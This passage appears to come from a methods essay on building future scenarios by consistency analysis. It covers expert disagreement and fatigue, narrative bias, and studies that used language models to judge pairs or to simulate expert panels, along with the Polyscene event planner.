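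### How much agreement is enough?

Cooke (2007) expects experts on an uncertain subject to be uncertain themselves, and typically to give different answers. He argues that formal methods for questioning them can't have agreement as their goal, because experts come to agree through science itself. In a CCA, however, a group discusses each pair and enters a single verdict, so the finished table doesn't show who disagreed. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues report general agreement that structured group work reduces bias, but continuing dispute over how best to collect and combine the judgements. A facilitator therefore has good reason to use a group, but no settled rule for combining the members' opinions into one verdict. She can at least ask members to mark the pairs alone before they talk, and keep those marks.

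Two groups can give the same verdict on most pairs and still disagree about which ones to reject, because most pairs are compatible. Suppose two groups each reject 98 of the 981 pairs in Kilian and colleagues' list, and their verdicts match on 90 per cent of the pairs. If each group had picked its 98 at random, their verdicts would still have matched on about 82 per cent (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). At 90 per cent, they differ on 98 pairs, so each group has rejected 49 pairs that the other kept, and they share only 49 rejections.

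If rejections are random, as the earlier formula for survivors assumes, each group is left with about 1,000 combinations, and only about 6 of these appear on both lists. Real lists would probably overlap more, because judges reject pairs in clusters. But 90 per cent agreement doesn't show that another group would have reached the same scenarios.

Fatigue may also distort the judgements. At one minute per pair, 981 verdicts take more than 16 hours, and scoring influences in both directions takes twice as long. A tired group may exclude too few pairs by leaving whole blocks blank, which counts every pair in them as compatible, or too many by accepting whatever X the first speaker suggests. A facilitator could test for this with little extra effort by repeating thirty of the first day's pairs on the last day, or by having two groups work through the blocks in opposite orders.

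### When a good story makes a future seem likely

People often judge two events more likely to happen together than one of them alone if the two make a good story. This error is called the conjunction fallacy. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about a break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Forecasters who were asked about a break together with a Soviet invasion of Poland gave a higher probability than those who were asked about a break alone. FRI's forecasters made the same kind of error in their first answers about extinction.

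In *The Rise of the Futurists*, a Brookings Institution paper on scenarios of AI and security, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) warn that a vivid AI scenario will seem more likely the more events it contains. For example, a reader may find it hard to believe that the US and China will sign a binding AI treaty by 2032. She may find it easier to believe that an AI system will shut down hospitals in both countries in 2030, and that the shock will lead them to sign the treaty by 2032. The second version gives her a reason for the treaty, but it cannot be more likely than the first, because every future that fits the second also fits the first.

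A CCA gives some protection against the influence of a narrative, because judges see only two values at a time. They still have to imagine how the two could occur together, so a pair that fits a familiar story is more likely to seem plausible. If nobody can think of a story, the group may reject a pair that is merely unfamiliar. Asking how a pair could come about helps most if someone writes down the best account before anyone marks an X.

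The danger is greater once a team has written up a few surviving combinations in detail. Montgomery and Nelson note that planners who receive several scenarios often fix on one, and tend to accept those that match what they already believe. They cite the neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher, who points out that 90 per cent of RAND's nuclear-war scenarios in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. In her view, planning for surprise attacks led to weapons on hair-trigger alert, which made an accidental war more likely.

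### A language model that argues each pair

Some groups now use language models to reduce the work. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024) builds scenarios of Earth a thousand years from now to explore what signs of technology astronomers might look for on other planets. It uses two GMA tables, one for society and one for technology. Claude, Anthropic's language model, first assessed the pairs, giving short arguments for and against the consistency of each. The researchers then reviewed its assessments and gave each pair a final score from 0 (no consistency) to 3 (high consistency).

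| Table | Combinations | Pairs | Lowest score they kept | Pairs rejected | Combinations left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy, politics and society | 16 | 20 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| Technology | 360 | 113 | 3 | 50 | 11 |

Crossing the two tables gives 16 × 360 = 5,760 combinations before the CCA and 3 × 11 = 33 after it. The researchers rejected 17 of the 33 in a further check, then merged similar ones among the remaining 16, leaving ten scenarios.

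They say that the model saved a lot of time but made "some erroneous assessments". Their account of the procedure doesn't include the number of errors, so it is hard for another group to judge how much checking it would need to do. Montgomery and Nelson describe anchoring, in which a first estimate becomes the basis for all later ones. Researchers who read the model's assessments before forming their own may correct only the obvious mistakes. Scoring a sample of pairs first would show how much the model's assessments influence them.

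The human researchers, Haqq-Misra and colleagues, made the choices that are easiest to question. They kept pairs with a score of 2, "moderate consistency", in the society table but removed them from the technology table. They explain that the technology table was fairly large and that fewer combinations would make the later analysis easier. Some of the 50 rejected pairs may therefore have been removed to keep the number of combinations manageable, although the researchers describe all 50 as "inconsistent or unlikely".

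One exclusion also fits poorly with the finished scenarios. A technology parameter records the smallest scale at which technological systems connect, and no combination with a scale above a micrometre survived. The researchers say early civilisations worked at a much larger scale than today's. In their scenario Living with the Land, high technology has passed its peak and people live by simple tools and crafts. They give this world a scale between a nanometre and a micrometre, but the excluded value seems to suit it better. A reader would notice this possible mistake only by comparing the scenario with the definitions.

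In the further check, the researchers gave each half of a combination a guiding metaphor and rejected combinations whose metaphors didn't fit together. The metaphor for a world with a single ruler was the "philosopher-king", which fitted only one of the eleven technology combinations, the one that resembles the present. As a result, none of the ten scenarios has an autocrat who re-engineers the planet. Yet a single ruler might well be able to impose planetary engineering, which the researchers define as designed and directed development. The check may therefore have excluded a possible future for lack of a fitting story.

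### One model playing five experts

*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, the energy study that took its CIB scores from language models, also leaves the judging to a model. The study has not been peer reviewed. A single model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, played five experts on Germany's energy transition, covering policy, technology, infrastructure, society and the international context. The simulated experts were prompted to argue, challenge each other and avoid agreeing too quickly, but they had to reach one answer on every item.

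The simulated panel chose 15 parameters with three values each, which form about 14.3 million combinations. It then had to score 1,890 influences (15 × 14 = 210 directed links, with nine cells each) and rate its confidence in each score, which is more than most human panels would be willing to do. The researchers divided the work into batches so that the model would not run out of room for the discussion, and reminded it of the task between batches.

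For validation, the researchers kept the full transcripts of the simulated workshops, more than 250,000 words, so that anyone can look up the argument behind a score. This is more than most scenario teams publish, and the transcripts would help a reader find a bad argument. But a score can be wrong even if the argument for it is convincing, and they did not compare the model's scores with those of human experts.

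It is doubtful that five experts played by one model count as five judges. Judges are useful in numbers because their errors differ and partly cancel out. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of ρ, and the judges are otherwise equally accurate, their average is only as precise as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.8, which is only an illustration, five judges are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and fifty are worth hardly more. Human experts who read the same journals also share errors. Five roles played by one model share their training data and everything the model has got wrong about German energy, so their correlation is probably higher. The instruction to argue produces disagreement in the transcript, but it can't supply knowledge that the model lacks.

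A footnote in the study suggests using a different model for each expert. That would probably help, though models trained on much the same text may still make the same mistakes. Researchers could check for shared mistakes by asking human specialists to score a random sample of the 1,890 cells. If the simulated policy and technology experts, asked separately, were wrong about the same cells, researchers should treat them as a single judge.

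The study's sensitivity test can't settle how far to trust the judgements, because it only shows whether a scenario can withstand scattered mistakes, and a single model is more likely to make mistakes that point the same way. The researchers added random errors to the scores, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and measured how often a combination stayed consistent. Each value's sum is made up of 14 scores, so independent errors of that size partly cancel and typically shift it by about 1.1. If the model overrates one value by 0.3 in all 14 scores, the errors don't cancel and the sum is 4.2 too high.

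The researchers also warn that a combination can pass the CIB test and still not make a coherent story. The path they selected seems to be an example. Its written summary places the decisive shift in 2035, but the underlying emissions figures stay flat through 2040 and change only in 2045, when a random draw that the simulation allows between periods makes policy stricter. A reader who takes the summary as an account of causes will look for a political reason that doesn't exist. The researchers suggest checking the storyline before using it for a decision.

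### When an exclusion outlasts its reason

Even a sound exclusion can become wrong, because people judge how two parameters are related from past experience, and the relationship may not hold in the future they are describing. Montgomery and Nelson advise scenario writers to avoid heroic assumptions, such as relying on machine-learning methods that don't yet exist. This advice is sensible for a plan covering the next two years, but a group that applied it to 2045 would be assuming that two decades of research will produce no new methods.

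Ritchey asks groups to write down why they rejected a pair. The note is more useful if they also record what period the evidence comes from and what would reopen the question. For a lone inventor using today's methods, the note might read: "Individuals can't afford the computing power, as of 2026. Reconsider if the cost of training a leading model falls below $1 million." Someone then has to check the price each year, which is much less work than repeating the CCA.

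A pair can also change from impossible to possible within one scenario. Inspectors may have no way to verify an AI treaty in 2028 but have a reliable one by 2038. A judge who marks the pair "binding treaty" and "many developers" with an X because of conditions in 2028 also rules out the later treaty. The group can avoid this by adding dates to the values and putting "binding treaty by 2030" and "binding treaty by 2040" in separate parameters.

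However, giving every parameter in the 81-combination example two dates would raise the number of combinations to 6,561 and the number of pairs from 54 to 252. Giving only the treaty a second date would result in 243 combinations and 90 pairs. It therefore makes sense to date only the parameters whose exclusions depend on when something happens.

The most serious error is to stop looking for signs of a future after ruling it out. Montgomery and Nelson give the example of the FBI and the US aviation authority, which did not act on warnings before September 2001 that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons, because officials thought such a plot highly unlikely. This happened without a formal exclusion, which makes such warnings easier to ignore. An analyst who receives a report that fits no scenario on the list may dismiss it. Keeping a separate list of the excluded pairs, each with an early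 sign that it might be happening after all, would let her check the report against those too.

### Putting exclusions back

A group that doubts its exclusions can remove them one at a time and see which combinations return. In the example with 81 combinations, 58 survive the three exclusions. Allowing a short timeline with a slow takeoff brings back 8, allowing a fast takeoff with many developers brings back 6, and allowing many developers with a binding treaty brings back 5. The group should spend its time on the exclusions whose removal brings back the most combinations, or brings back a future that needs a different plan.

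This test drops one exclusion at a time, so it misses combinations that two exclusions both remove. Dropping only the alignment rule of the Centre for Future Generations brings back 42 combinations, and so does dropping only its rivalry rule. Dropping both brings back 126, because another 42 break both rules. In those 42, nobody has automated AI research, alignment is unsolved, and the US and China are in an escalating rivalry, much as in the British scenario Open Frontier.

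Testing rules in pairs solves this and is manageable for a short list. Four rules form only six pairs, but 98 exclusions, each rejecting one pair of values, form 4,753. Testing a list that long would have to concentrate on exclusions that share a value. Groups that use a graded scale can also change the cut-off. Haqq-Misra and colleagues could have applied the cut-off of 2 to both tables and reported which technology combinations were no longer excluded.

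The selection of a few scenarios from the survivors offers another chance to limit the damage. Henrik Carlsen and colleagues, and separately Steven Lord and colleagues, proposed in 2016 that planners choose scenarios that differ from one another as much as possible. A simple measure is the number of parameters on which two combinations have different values. In the 58 survivors, it is possible to find three that differ on all four parameters:

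| Timeline | Takeoff | Developers | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| short | fast | one | binding |
| medium | moderate | few | voluntary |
| long | slow | many | none |

Each value appears once in the three scenarios, so a planner who uses them will at least have considered many developers and a binding treaty, though not in the same future. Three combinations chosen because they seem natural could easily leave some values out. However, the three scenarios contain only 18 of the 51 acceptable pairs of values, and covering all 51 would take at least nine scenarios.

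Choosing for diversity can't bring back an excluded future. It also favours the most unusual surviving combinations, which may be unusual because the judges overlooked a reason to reject them, so somebody should read each chosen combination as a whole. The diversity measure treats every parameter as equally important, so two scenarios may differ on three minor points and still call for the same policy.

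### Planning the events that lead to a future

*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) makes diversity the aim from the start. It objects that morphological analysis and CIB return an end state without the events that lead to it. This is true of morphological analysis but less fair to CIB, whose succession procedure traces steps from one combination to the next, although no actor decides to take them.

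The Polyscene program starts from a description of the present, a list of possible events and the aims of each actor. Every event has conditions and effects. For instance, a country can strike another only if it has massed forces against that country or the two are already at war. The program then searches all sequences of up to five events and returns one for each different outcome. A sequence counts only if the actors have reasons for what they do and the events are connected. It must also change something the planner cares about and end differently from what she expected.

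Abdelwahed and colleagues tried Polyscene on six countries: China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. They started from the situation on 1 January 2021. The countries form 15 pairs, and if each pair is either at war or at peace, there are 32,768 combinations. Polyscene reached eight of them. Five pairs are at war in at least one of the eight, and three of those wars happened by 1 January 2026: Russia with Ukraine, Iran with Israel, and Iran with the United States. None of the ten pairs that were at peace in all eight combinations fought in that period.

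Five of the 15 pairs picked at random would have had only about a 2 per cent chance of including all three wars. But the researchers chose the six countries after the wars had begun, and they present the comparison as an illustration rather than an independent test. Their starting point also described Iran as already hostile to Israel, Ukraine and the United States, which made those wars easier to reach.

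The sequences were less accurate than the outcomes. In the sequence that leads to war between Russia and Ukraine, Ukraine asks Iran for support against Russia, but Iran actually supplied Russia with drones. The program also did not find the combination that occurred in late June 2025, when all three wars were under way at once. None of its eight outcomes includes more than two wars. Allowing seven events gives eleven outcomes, but none of those includes more than two wars either.

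The limit on events therefore rules out scenarios that nobody has judged implausible. A second trial, on shipping routes, shows the same problem. Polyscene found that container lines might divert from the Suez Canal, as they did from December 2023 after attacks in the Red Sea. It missed the production stops that followed at European plants of Tesla, Volvo Cars and others, because in the model a factory stops only after a long series of late deliveries.

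Polyscene also relies on forbidden pairs. Abdelwahed and colleagues define consistency to allow rules involving any number of values, but their program accepts only rules that forbid two values from holding at the same time. Unlike a CCA, Polyscene checks these rules after every event. In the worked example, based on the oil crisis of 1973, a cartel can't maintain an embargo while it is divided. A story in which it imposes an embargo and then splits therefore fails at the split, although a cartel could be united at one date and divided at another.

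Applying Polyscene to AI would mean listing events such as a government restricting chip exports or a company having its model stolen. For the wars, the researchers could use an existing catalogue of events between states reported by news agencies. They had no catalogue for shipping, so they had to compile 17 kinds of event from the literature and decide their effects themselves. Polyscene can't return a future that depends on an event missing from the list. When drought restricted traffic through the Panama Canal, the shipping company Maersk moved some of its cargo across Panama by rail, but the model contained no railway. Similarly, a model in which governments race only after AI has automated research would never produce the rivalry that the Centre ruled out, however many events the planner allowed.
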